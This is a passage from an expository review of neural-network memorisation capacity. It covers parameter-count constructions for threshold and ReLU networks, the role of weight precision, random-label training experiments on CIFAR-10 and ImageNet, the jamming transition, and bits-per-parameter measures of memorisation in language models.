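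Their first layer only has to give every input a different list of zeros and ones. If the angle between two inputs is at least δ, a random hyperplane through the origin separates them with probability at least δ/(2π). A million inputs form about 500 billion pairs, but the probability that none of m random hyperplanes separates a given pair falls exponentially with m. If every pair is at least 0.1 radians apart, about 1,800 hyperplanes are enough to separate all the pairs with probability more than one half.

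The next layers compress these lists. Each new bit records whether the number of ones in a random selection of positions is odd or even. Two different lists differ in each new bit with probability one half, so about 40 bits are enough to keep a million inputs distinct. A few layers of threshold units can calculate these bits.

The network then uses the first bits of each code to sort the inputs into groups of at most √N. Each group has its own block of units in a wide layer. The network copies each input's code into its group's block and sets all other blocks to 0, so inputs from different groups share no active units in this layer. As in the construction of Yun and colleagues, each later unit fits one input from every group, so about √N of these units are enough to fit all the inputs. Only the first layer needs real-valued weights. All other weights are integers of size at most about log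 N. The power of the logarithm in the number of weights also falls from five to two.

The result must depend on the distance δ in some way. Rajput and colleagues construct sets of inputs with many tight clusters spread over a sphere, where a single hyperplane can usefully divide only a small share of the clusters. Any threshold network that can fit every labeling of such a set needs at least about 1/√δ units in its first layer, up to logarithmic factors. This leaves a gap between the lower bound of 1/√δ and the upper bound of 1/δ on the width of the first layer.

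### When the geometry of the data replaces N

A network that only has to fit one labeling can be much smaller. Dirksen and colleagues, in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, measure the difficulty of a data set by covering each of its two classes with balls centred on samples. A ball's radius can be almost as large as the distance from its centre to the nearest centre in the other class. A few large balls can therefore cover the samples far from the boundary between the classes, and only samples near the boundary need small balls.

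Suppose this takes M₁ balls for one class and M₂ for the other, the centres of opposite classes are at least δ apart, and all inputs have length at most R. A randomised algorithm then finds, with high probability, a threshold network with two hidden layers that fits the labels. The number of parameters is of the order

R·(d + M₁)·(log(2M₁M₂)/δ + ω),

where ω measures how widely the samples spread within a ball, relative to the distance to the other class. The number of samples does not appear. If each class forms one compact cluster, then M₁ = M₂ = 1, and the same bound covers any number of samples in these clusters, even infinitely many. Since M₂ appears only inside the logarithm, it is best to let M₁ stand for the class that needs fewer balls.

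If the labels follow no pattern, nearly every sample may need its own ball. The number of hidden units then grows in proportion to N, which is worse than the √N of the best threshold constructions. Dirksen and colleagues prove that this growth is a limitation of their algorithm, not just of their analysis. Their result complements the counting rule by explaining why structured data can need far fewer connections, but it does not improve the worst case.

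### Networks with shared weights

In a convolutional network, the usual design for images before transformers, the number of connections is a poor measure of the number of parameters, because the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in the image. A filter as large as a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 weights. Applying it at all 1,024 positions, wrapping around at the edges, creates about 3.1 million connections, but they share the same 3,072 parameters. The volume-zero argument depends on the number of parameters, so fitting N arbitrary real labels still takes at least N parameters, however many connections share them.

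Sharing weights can also change which samples count as different. If the output does not change when the image shifts, fitting one image also fits all its shifted copies. In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen and colleagues therefore define the distance between two images as the smallest distance over all possible shifts. They cover the classes with balls as before, but each ball also includes the neighbourhoods of all shifted copies of its centre.

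For images of H by W pixels with L colour channels, the resulting threshold network has on the order of (L + M)·H·W·K parameters, where M is the number of balls needed for one class and K is the number of filters in the first layer. K grows only logarithmically with the number of shifts, so accounting for all 1,024 positions adds little to the number of filters. Dirksen and colleagues know of only one earlier theorem on how many samples a convolutional network can fit. Nguyen and Hein proved it in 2018 for continuous activations, and it requires a layer with at least as many units as samples.

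## How depth and precise weights reduce the number of parameters

A ReLU network can fit N samples with far fewer than N parameters if the inputs are separated, the labels come from a finite list, and the weights can have thousands of digits. In *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (2020), Park, Lee and colleagues proved that about N^(2/3) parameters are enough. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir then lowered this to about √N in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*. For a million samples, N^(2/3) is 10,000 and √N is 1,000, but these figures leave out large constants and logarithmic factors.

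### Writing the samples into the weights

Both constructions store many labels in the digits of one weight and use later layers to extract them. The √N construction has four steps.

1. Project the inputs onto a line and stretch it until any two of them are at least 2 apart. Rounding each position down then gives N different integers, no two of them adjacent.
2. Sort the positions and divide them into blocks. For each block, write the integers one after another as the digits of one long number, and the labels as the digits of another.
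3. Build a group of layers that takes a position and outputs the two long numbers of its block.
4. Add layers that extract the integers and labels from these numbers, one pair at a time. If an integer matches the position, they add its label to the output.

Suppose the projection puts four inputs at 2.3, 5.1, 7.8 and 11.4, with labels 3, 1, 4 and 2. In decimal notation, with two digits per integer, two blocks of two samples look like this:

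| Position | Integer | Label | Block | Integers in the block | Labels in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 02 | 3 | A | 0205 | 31 |
| 5.1 | 05 | 1 | A | 0205 | 31 |
| 7.8 | 07 | 4 | B | 0711 | 42 |
| 11.4 | 11 | 2 | B | 0711 | 42 |

For the input at 7.8, the block-selecting layers output 0711 and 42. The next layers extract 07 and 4. Since 7.8 lies between 7 and 8, they add 4 to the output. They then extract 11 and 2 but add nothing, since 7.8 does not lie between 11 and 12. The final output is 4, as required.

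The block-selecting layers compute a function of the position that equals 205 up to 5.1, rises in a straight line to 711 at 7.8, and stays there. No input lies between 5.1 and 7.8, so the values on the slope don't matter. A similar function changes from 31 to 42. These functions need a few weights per block, however many samples a block contains.

The extracting layers contain no information about the data, so the same layers work for every block. There are √N blocks of √N samples each. Selecting a block takes about √N layers, and going through its samples takes about √N steps. No layer has more than 12 units, so the total number of parameters is also about √N, up to logarithmic factors.

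### Extracting digits with ReLUs

The actual network uses binary digits. It extracts them with the triangle function

φ(z) = ReLU(ReLU(2z) − ReLU(4z − 2)),

which rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = ½ and falls back to 0 at z = 1. Applying φ repeatedly gives a zigzag with twice as many teeth each time. After i applications, z lies on a falling part of the zigzag exactly when its i-th binary digit after the point is 1. To detect this, the network processes two slightly different copies of z. On a falling part, the larger copy gives the smaller output.

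For example, 5 is 101 in binary. Dividing it by 8 gives 0.625, and the network adds 1/32 to one copy and 1/16 to the other.

| Applications of φ | Smaller copy | Larger copy | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65625 | 0.6875 | |
| 1 | 0.6875 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

The difference between the copies doubles with each application, so its size is known in advance, and one rescaled ReLU turns it into exactly 0 or 1. A few more ReLUs compare the extracted integer with the position and output m = 1 if they match and m = 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU(Mm − M + y), where M is larger than any label, then outputs the label y if m = 1 and 0 if m = 0.

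### From N^(2/3) to √N

Park and colleagues store only the labels. They reserve a slot for every integer in the range of positions, even those where no input lies. A table with K slots needs about √K parameters, so the range has to be short, but it can be longer than N² after the projection.

One layer can halve the range by shifting its upper half and wrapping it onto the lower half. A shift fails only if it moves an input from the upper half onto an input in the lower half. At most N²/4 pairs have one input from each half, and each pair rules out one shift, so a suitable shift exists as long as the halved range has more than N²/4 integers. Below that size, shortening the range to K integers takes about N²/K units. The two counts, N²/K and √K, are equal when K = N^(4/3), and both are then N^(2/3).

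The √N construction also stores the integers, so it needs no empty slots and the range can stay long. An integer from a range of length R takes about log₂R binary digits. For inputs in a ball of radius 1, R is 10N²√(πd)/δ, so the number of digits grows only logarithmically with N, d and 1/δ.

### The number of bits stays about N

These networks have few parameters, but each parameter holds about √N bits, so together they still hold about N bits. Fitting N samples requires at least about N bits in total, so a network with N^(1−ε) parameters needs at least about N^ε bits per parameter.

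Vardi and colleagues show how to reach this limit, up to logarithmic factors, for any ε between 0 and ½. For weights of about b bits, they divide the data into N/b² subsets of b² samples and fit each subset with its own subnetwork of about b parameters. Each subnetwork outputs 0 on the other subsets, so the outputs can be added. For a million samples with yes/no labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, this gives:

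| Bits per parameter | Subsets | Samples per subset | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

More precision than this does not help, because a network needs about √N parameters even with unlimited precision. If the number of classes grows like a power of N, the network needs at least on the order of √(N log N) parameters, so some of the logarithmic factors are unavoidable.

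Precise weights are useful only in a network deep enough to extract their digits. Vardi and colleagues' construction with at most L layers needs about N/L parameters, up to logarithmic factors. It places N/L² subnetworks side by side and fits L² samples with each. No construction can do much better, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that the VC dimension is at most of order L·p·log p. A ReLU network with a fixed number of layers therefore needs at least on the order of N/log N parameters, however precise its weights are.

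The same method works for transformers. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that about √N parameters are enough to assign a label to each of N token sequences, and that the sequence length n hardly affects this number. If every token in a sequence needs its own label, about √(nN) parameters are enough. The one-layer transformers that Madden and colleagues studied need far more parameters because they have to fit lists of real-valued probabilities and lack the depth to extract digits.

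### When about N parameters are necessary again

Exact real-valued labels have infinitely many digits, so a weight with finitely many digits cannot store them. The volume-zero argument applies however precise the weights are, so a ReLU network needs at least N parameters to fit every real-valued labeling. If the outputs only have to be within ε of the labels, one can divide the range of labels into about 1/ε classes and use the √N construction. As ε shrinks, the number of parameters then grows only with log(1/ε).

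The linear bound also applies if the inputs can be extremely close together. Siegel proved this for minimum distances below e^(−cN). In the √N construction, each position would then take on the order of N digits, so storing positions would no longer save parameters. Siegel concludes that digit extraction cannot work for irregularly spaced inputs in general. For a million samples and c = 1, however, e^(−cN) is about 10^(−434,000), far below the smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit floating-point format.

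Extra parameters can also keep the labels stable when the inputs change slightly. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) require the network to give the correct label everywhere in a ball around each sample. They measure the ball's radius as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between inputs with different labels. For N samples with d numbers each, about √N parameters are still enough if ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), which is about four billionths for a million photographs with 3,072 numbers each.

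For larger balls, their construction uses on the order of N·d^(1/4)·√ρ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. This reaches order N when ρ is 1/(5√d), or about 0.4% for these photographs. For larger ρ, the number grows like N·d²·ρ⁴. Kim and colleagues also prove lower bounds that increase with ρ, but there is a wide gap between these and the number their construction uses, so it is unknown whether intermediate values of ρ require order N parameters.

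A network built by the √N construction also makes no useful prediction for most new inputs. It outputs 0 whenever a position is far from all the integers stored in its block, whatever the labels of nearby samples are. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* that for almost any data distribution, some network with about √N parameters fits the training samples but predicts poorly on new ones. They also show that for any fixed width, there are distributions of higher-dimensional inputs on which no network of that width predicts well after fitting the training samples.

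### Trading width for depth

Vardi and colleagues fix either the width or the largest depth. Yang and Yang give a family of constructions in which both can vary. For a fixed input dimension, minimum distance δ and C classes, a ReLU network of width W and depth L can fit N samples if

W²L²·log W is of order N(log(1/δ) + log C).

The sum in brackets corresponds to the number of digits needed to store one position and one label. A wider, shallower version of the network extracts several samples of a block at once and several digits per layer. Extracting k digits in one layer takes about 2^k units, which is why log W appears in the formula.

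The network has WL hidden units and about W²L connections. If we ignore logarithmic factors, fitting a million samples requires WL to be about 1,000. Ten layers of 100 units meet this requirement with about 100,000 connections, and 100 layers of ten units meet it with about 10,000. For discrete labels and very precise weights, the number of units is a better guide to capacity than the number of connections. The opposite is true for real-valued labels, because fitting them exactly requires W²L to be of order N at any separation, and Yang and Yang show that this is also enough.

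They prove that W²L² must be at least of the order of the larger of

N·log C / (log N + log C) and min{N, log²(1/δ)}.

If 1/δ and C both grow like powers of N, this matches the construction up to a constant factor for suitable widths. With a fixed number of classes, the gap is a factor of order log N.

For much closer inputs, the minimum number of parameters is less certain. If δ is e^(−√N) and the number of classes is fixed, the lower bound is of order √N, but the constant-width construction uses order N^(3/4) parameters. For a million samples, these are about 1,000 and 32,000, ignoring constant factors. The two bounds match when log(1/δ) is of order N, where both are linear in N.

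### Weights with 16 or 32 bits

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that, in practice, the hardware fixes the precision of the weights. A standard 32-bit number uses one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its digits. The bfloat16 format, common in machine learning, has only seven bits for the digits. Some language models restrict weights to −1, 0 and 1.

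For a million colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, scaled as before to be at least 1/14,000 apart, the √N construction needs 64 binary digits per position and stores more than 200 positions in a single number. A 32-bit weight could not hold even one. Extraction would also fail because the two copies of an n-digit number differ only at about the (n + 2)-th digit, so a 32-bit format can round both to the same value when n is more than about 22.

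The construction would also save no parameters at this size. With the block sizes that Vardi and colleagues choose, it has about 57,000 layers. A fully connected network with that many layers of 12 units has about nine million parameters, or nine per sample, although most of them would be zero. For a trillion such samples, the same calculation gives about 11 billion parameters, or one for every 90 samples. Vardi and colleagues chose a simple construction over one with smaller constants, so these counts could be reduced.

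Park and colleagues calculate that their method needs 0.7 million parameters for the million images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An arbitrary labeling of these images contains about ten million bits, so the parameters must hold at least 14 bits each on average. For the 15.8 million labelled objects in Open Images, which has 600 classes, the method needs 4.5 million parameters. These would have to hold about 32.4 bits each on average, slightly more than a 32-bit weight can store. Some of the method's weights need much higher precision than these averages, up to order N^(2/3) bits.

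Ordinary precision is enough for the linear rule, even though computers round the result of every operation. Rounding can completely change an answer. For example, if δ is small enough, a computer rounds 1 + δ to 1, so it evaluates (1 + δ − 1)/δ as 0 instead of 1. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* that on the order of N parameters can fit N samples when all inputs, weights and operations use a standard format such as bfloat16 or 32-bit floating point. Their result holds for threshold networks, and for ReLU networks under a mild condition on the inputs.

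Counting bits shows that a network with 16-bit weights needs at least N/16 parameters to fit arbitrary yes/no labels. A constant multiple of N is enough, so at fixed precision the minimum number of parameters is proportional to N at any depth. The bit count is the more basic rule because it also covers the networks with √N parameters. The rule that p should be about N is the bit count applied to weights of ordinary precision. That rule still holds up to logarithmic factors for much more precise weights if the network has only a few layers.

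It is an open question whether gradient descent can find weights that store data in this way. Park, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training residual networks with about 50,000 parameters each on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Deeper and narrower networks fit more of the training labels in both collections. On new images, they did better on SVHN but worse on CIFAR-10. In a second test on CIFAR-10, networks with 15 channels per layer (a measure of width) fit more than 99% of the training labels, but networks with only five did not. In theory, a fully connected network with three units per layer can fit the training data if it is deep enough and its weights are precise enough.

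## Experiments: image networks trained on random labels

Most of the constructions in the proofs use weights that training is very unlikely to produce. To see what ordinary training can do, Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors trained several popular image networks on images with random labels. Their paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, won one of three best paper awards at ICLR 2017, a leading machine learning conference. An updated version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

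### Six versions of CIFAR-10

The method is a variant of the randomization test from statistics. Researchers train the same network on the real data and on a copy with random labels. The random labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can fit them only by storing them.

Zhang's team used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They kept the central 28 by 28 pixels of each, or 2,352 numbers per input, and prepared six versions of the data:

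- True labels: the original data.
- Partially corrupted labels: each image has a fixed probability of getting a random class instead of its own label.
- Random labels: every image gets a random class.
- Shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixels applies to all images.
- Random pixels: each image has its own random rearrangement.
- Gaussian noise: random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original images replace the pixels.

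Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, whose structure ignores which pixels are neighbours, but it does affect a convolutional network, whose filters detect patterns in small patches.

The team trained two convolutional networks, small versions of Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected ones. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of samples instead of the whole training set. They used the same settings for the random data as for the true labels, including the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

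| Network | Parameters | Parameters per image | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 33 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 28 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 35 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 24 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

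With ten classes, guessing gives a test accuracy of about 10%. The networks did no better, so they learned nothing useful about new images from the random labels. But even the least accurate network reproduced all but about 330 of the 50,000 training labels.

Training on random labels started slowly, because each label was at first unrelated to what the network had learned from the others. Once the error began to fall, it fell quickly, and training took only a small multiple of the total time needed for the true labels. The networks also fit the training set at every level of partial label corruption. As the share of random labels grew, training took longer and the error on new images rose towards 90%.

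The networks also fit the images with shuffled pixels, random pixels or Gaussian noise. For the last two, the error began to fall sooner than for photographs with random labels. Zhang's team suggests that random images are farther apart than photographs of the same class, which would make it easier to give them arbitrary labels. This fits the theorems in which the required network size depends on the distance between inputs.

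### ImageNet and regularisation

The team repeated the test on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A larger network, Inception V3, reproduced 95.20% of the random labels, compared with 99.53% of the true ones. It got about 61,000 random labels wrong. Zhang's team thought it could probably have fit them all with different training settings, but they did not try to adjust the settings.

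Both figures are for training without regularisation. Regularisation methods restrict a network during training to improve its predictions on new data. For example, weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Inception V3 still fit 87.81% of the random labels on ImageNet with weight decay, and 91.18% with both methods.

The published version of *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* adds a similar test on CIFAR-10. With the usual amount of weight decay, the small Inception and the network with three hidden layers still fit all the random labels. The network with one hidden layer fit 99.21% of them, and AlexNet failed to converge.

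The team also tried data augmentation, which alters each image slightly every time it is used in training, so the network has to give the same arbitrary label to many versions of one photograph. The small Inception reached a training accuracy of 99.93% with random cropping, and 99.28% with random mirroring and rotations of up to 25 degrees. For these runs, the team had to train for longer and change a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. Regularisation made random labels harder to fit, but at ordinary strength it usually did not stop the networks from fitting nearly all of them.

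### Comparing the results with the parameter count

These networks have far more parameters than the counting arguments require. At 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception's parameters hold about 53 million bits, while an arbitrary labeling of CIFAR-10 takes 166,000 bits, or 0.3% of that. Even the smallest network that Zhang's team trained had 512 hidden ReLUs, several times as many as the construction by Yun and colleagues needs. The ImageNet labels contain about 12.8 million bits, and Inception V3 has just under 25 million parameters, or about 19 per image.

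Zhang's team was surprised that training found weights that fit the random labels. They had expected it to fail or slow down substantially, and the NP-completeness result for small networks shows that finding such weights can be very hard in the worst case. Because the networks could memorise their training data, an inability to do so cannot explain their good predictions on new images.

These experiments provide little evidence about how many parameters a network needs, because all the networks were large for their training sets. Finding the limit requires adding samples or removing parameters until training fails.

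### The largest training set a network can fit

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues add samples, and the largest set that a network fits perfectly is their measure of its capacity.

A failure counts only if training has reached a minimum of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss must have stopped falling for ten epochs (passes through the training set), and its slope must be close to zero. The loss must also not curve downwards in any direction by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise the weights might be at a saddle point, from which training could reduce the loss further. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also tried requiring the network to fit only 98% of the labels, which made little difference.

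Large networks can fit all of a small collection such as CIFAR-10, so the team generated 20 million artificial images in ten classes. On these images, the number of random labels a network could fit was well below its number of parameters, but grew roughly in proportion to it. With the true labels, convolutional networks fit more images than they had parameters, while fully connected networks did not.

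In one experiment, they replaced a convolutional network's usual 32-bit parameters with four times as many 8-bit ones, keeping the total number of bits the same. The 8-bit network fit about one random label for every four parameters, or one per 32 bits of weights. A label from ten classes contains 3.3 bits, so the labels contain about a tenth as many bits as the weights.

Convolutional networks fit more samples per parameter than fully connected networks or vision transformers, even when the labels were random, so their advantage can't come only from being better at recognising what the images show. Shuffling the pixels reduced the number of images that convolutional networks could fit but didn't affect fully connected networks. Replacing the images with Gaussian noise let both fit more samples, probably because the noise inputs were farther apart.

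Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, into fewer, larger ones. The fewer classes there were, the fewer random labels the networks could fit. If storage space set the limit, the networks should have fit more labels with fewer classes, because a random label contains 6.6 bits with 100 classes but only one bit with two. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that with few classes, random labeling puts more images of unrelated things in the same class, which conflicts with the network's tendency to treat similar images alike. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that training fails before the weights run out of storage space.

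SGD fit more images with true labels than full-batch gradient descent did, which is surprising because many researchers think the randomness in SGD acts as regularisation. SGD had no advantage on random labels, so it does not seem to be better at storing arbitrary information. Weight decay reduced the number of images a network could fit.

In another experiment, the team trained a smaller set of numbers that control all of a network's weights through a fixed random projection. The network then fit more random labels per trained number. Ordinary networks therefore seem to waste many of their parameters, at least with standard training. The experiments cover many factors but only a few settings of each, so the size of each effect is less certain than its direction.

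### The jamming transition

A group of physicists looked for the limit in small fully connected networks, mostly by removing parameters. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2018) compares training with packing particles into a box. At low density, the particles can move until none overlap. Above a critical density, some overlaps always remain and the packing jams. The network's parameters correspond to the particles' positions, and each sample the network has not fit corresponds to an overlapping pair.

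The inputs were random points on a sphere, each labeled 1 or −1 at random. Most runs used the hinge loss, which is zero for a sample once the network's output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least ½, so training can finish. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the weights grow but never reaches zero, which makes the transition harder to locate.

To find the transition, the team started with a network wide enough to fit all the samples and narrowed it, keeping the depth fixed, until training failed. Researchers call the smallest number of parameters that still fits the samples the interpolation threshold. For random labels, it grew in proportion to N, provided that training lasted long enough. With too few steps, no network they tested could fit the larger training sets. The training method shifted the threshold slightly, while depth and the number of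 input coordinates had almost no effect.

Geiger and colleagues located the threshold most precisely with networks of about 8,000 parameters, trained for up to ten million steps. These networks fit every sample when there were fewer than 2.8 samples per parameter and failed when there were more than 2.9. Between those ratios, training had not settled by the end of the run. A network of this size can therefore fit about 22,000 random yes/no labels. Just past the threshold, the number of samples that miss the required margin jumps to about 6,000, although the network still gives many of them the right sign.

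This is more than the two samples per weight that a single threshold unit can fit. It also exceeds the limit of about 2p from Sontag's theorem, but that limit applies to networks that must fit every labeling of every generic set of inputs, and Geiger and colleagues tested only typical labelings of typical inputs. The volume-zero argument doesn't apply either, since the outputs don't have to match exact values.

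### Why training does not get stuck in large networks

Geiger and colleagues also explain why training should succeed if a network has enough parameters. Their argument is based on how many samples the network must fail to fit for training to get stuck. It covers only yes/no labels and is not a full proof.

At a smooth minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. The curvature of the network's own function, multiplied by the remaining errors, adds downward curvature in a fixed share of the directions in parameter space, about half for ReLU networks. Each sample that the network has not fit adds upward curvature in one direction, so cancelling all the downward curvature requires at least p/2 unfit samples, where p is the number of parameters.

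ReLUs complicate the count because their corners create kinks in the loss. Weights can get stuck in a kink even if the loss curves downwards on either side. The team measured kinks in 21% to 25% of the directions, which lowers the required number of unfitted samples from p/2 to about p/4. This number cannot exceed N, so training can get stuck only if p is at most about 4N. For hyperbolic tangent units, which have no kinks, the share of downward directions was about 43%, so the limit is about 2.3N.

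The measured threshold of about 0.35 parameters per sample is far below the limit of four. The argument guarantees success only for much larger networks, but training usually succeeds with far fewer parameters.

The argument also assumes that almost all parameters affect the output. Geiger and colleagues checked this and found that the only redundancy came from rescaling, which makes one parameter redundant per hidden ReLU. They warn that the argument fails for badly chosen starting weights. For example, if all units in one layer are switched off on every input, the output is constant and training gets stuck however many parameters the network has.

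### Real labels need fewer parameters

The team repeated the experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks had to tell odd digits from even ones. The team described each image by only ten numbers, which capture the main differences between the images, to keep most of the weights from ending up in the first layer.

The networks needed far fewer parameters to fit the digits than to fit random data, and the difference grew with the number of samples. The threshold rose more slowly than N and might even level off for very large training sets. This makes sense if the network learns a rule that separates odd from even digits, because it can get most additional digits right without storing anything new. At the threshold, networks trained on at least 10,000 digits already classified more than 90% of new digits correctly.

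Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) conclude in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* that the threshold's position depends on the data and, for random labels, also on the training method, so it should not be assumed to be at p = N. They also found that the error on new images peaks near the threshold.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates how the threshold changes when only a fraction ε of the labels are random and the rest follow a rule. A linear model with the hinge loss can fit two samples per weight if all labels are random, and this number grows like ε^(−1/3) as ε approaches zero. When ε is small, dividing it by eight therefore doubles the number of samples the model can fit.

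### Why the measured limits differ

Geiger and colleagues found that networks could fit almost three samples per parameter, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found far less than one on random labels. The number of classes and the loss function may explain part of the difference.

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model*, a linear model trained with the squared loss can fit only one random label per weight, half as many as with the hinge loss. The squared loss requires each output to match its label exactly, so each sample imposes one equation. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) also finds a threshold of one sample per parameter with this loss, for networks with fixed random hidden units and trained output weights.

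When a network has several outputs, each sample imposes several equations. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) uses the squared loss to train a network with ten outputs, one per digit, on 1,000 MNIST images. The threshold is 10,000 parameters, or ten per sample.

| Model | Labels | Loss | Samples per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, calculated | Random, yes/no | Hinge | 2 |
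| Linear model, calculated | Random, yes/no | Squared | 1 |
| Fully connected ReLU network, about 8,000 parameters | Random, yes/no | Hinge | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| ReLU network with one hidden layer, MNIST | True, ten classes | Squared | 0.1 |

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues required only that the network choose the right class, which is easier than matching ten exact values. Counting equations can therefore explain only part of their low numbers. The inputs may also matter, because random points on a sphere are usually farther apart than images, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found noise easier to fit. Most of their networks were also much larger than those of Geiger and colleagues. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributes.

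The two groups also disagree about depth. Geiger and colleagues found that depth makes no difference when the number of parameters is fixed. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that adding layers increases capacity more per parameter than widening existing ones, even on random labels. The first result is for fully connected networks and the second mainly for convolutional networks and vision transformers, so both may be right. Geiger and colleagues had suggested that depth might help only in designs that exploit structure in the data, as convolutional networks do. Neither group found savings from depth close to those of the √N construction.

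### Recent measurements of width and training time

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks of eight different widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They stopped each run when the network had fit all the labels, or after 100 epochs. For random labels, the width needed to fit N images grew roughly like N^0.4 when the batch size and learning rate were the same for all training sets. The number of parameters p in these networks grows roughly with the square of the width, so the p needed grew roughly like N^0.8, slightly more slowly than N. For true labels, the exponent for the width was between 0.2 and 0.4.

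For images made of random pixels, the exponent was between 0.5 and 0.7, so p grows at least as fast as N. These images were the hardest to fit, whereas Zhang's team and Shwartz-Ziv's team had both found noise easier to fit than photographs with random labels. The limit of 100 epochs may explain part of this difference, because some runs with random pixels were unstable and a few might have succeeded with more time. Attri and Guth ran each combination of settings only once, so the exponents are rough.

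Attri and Guth's measurements of training time agree with the earlier finding that random labels slow training only moderately. According to the curves they fit to their data, a wide network trained on all 50,000 images took about 36 epochs to reach 95% training accuracy with random labels and about 12 with true labels.

The network needed fewer passes through the data (epochs) when there were more images to memorise. It took about 59 epochs with 3,125 randomly labelled images, compared with 36 for the full set. If the network stored each label separately, one would expect the number of epochs to stay the same, or to rise as the additional labels used up the network's capacity.

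Larger training sets may take fewer epochs because they contain more batches, so the network's weights change more often in each epoch. In these runs, the smallest set had about 29 updates per epoch and the largest had 463. But the number of epochs also fell when Attri and Guth used larger batches for larger sets, which kept the number of updates per epoch about the same. They raised the learning rate along with the batch size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of having more images, and the cause is still unknown.

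Attri and Guth also trained 20 copies of one network on the same random labels, each from different starting weights. All the copies learned the training labels almost perfectly, but they made confident and conflicting predictions on new images. Many different functions fit the same labels, and the starting weights influence which one a network learns.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network on its true labels and adds a second set of output layers, which learn to predict random labels from the network's internal responses. For convolutional networks of different widths on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, the accuracy of these added layers closely tracked how well the same networks fit random labels when all their weights were trained to do so. One can therefore estimate, during ordinary training on true labels, how much a network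 could memorise.

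## Language models: capacity measured in bits per parameter

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a text, so a 1,000-token document contains about 1,000 predictions to fit. Some need hardly any storage. Almost any model predicts "America" after "the United States of", but it has to store the digits of a phone number one by one. Two training sets with the same number of documents, or even of tokens, can therefore require very different amounts of memory.

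Bits are a better unit because they measure how much of a text a model could not have predicted. They also put the earlier results on the same scale. A random yes/no label carries one bit, so a threshold unit can store two bits per weight, and the small ReLU networks of Geiger and colleagues stored almost three bits per parameter.

### Memorised bits

A model that predicts text can also compress it. If the model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), arithmetic coding can encode x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. This is the code length of x under the model. A token with probability ½ adds one bit to the code length, and a token with probability 1/1,024 adds ten.

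Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on sequences of random tokens and compared code lengths before and after. A token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 such tokens carries 704 bits. The memorised bits of a sequence are this entropy minus its code length under the trained model, or zero if the difference is negative:

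m(x) = max(0, 704 − code length of x).

For example, if the trained model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, the code length is 64 bits and the model has memorised 640 bits. If the probability is 90%, the code length is about 10 bits and the model has memorised about 694.

A model can save bits on an unseen random sequence only by luck. There are 2^704 possible sequences, and their probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^684 of them can have a code length of 684 bits or less. The model therefore saves 20 bits or more on at most about one unseen sequence in a million. Random sequences, like random labels, follow no general rule that a model could learn, so any substantial saving must come from storing the sequence.

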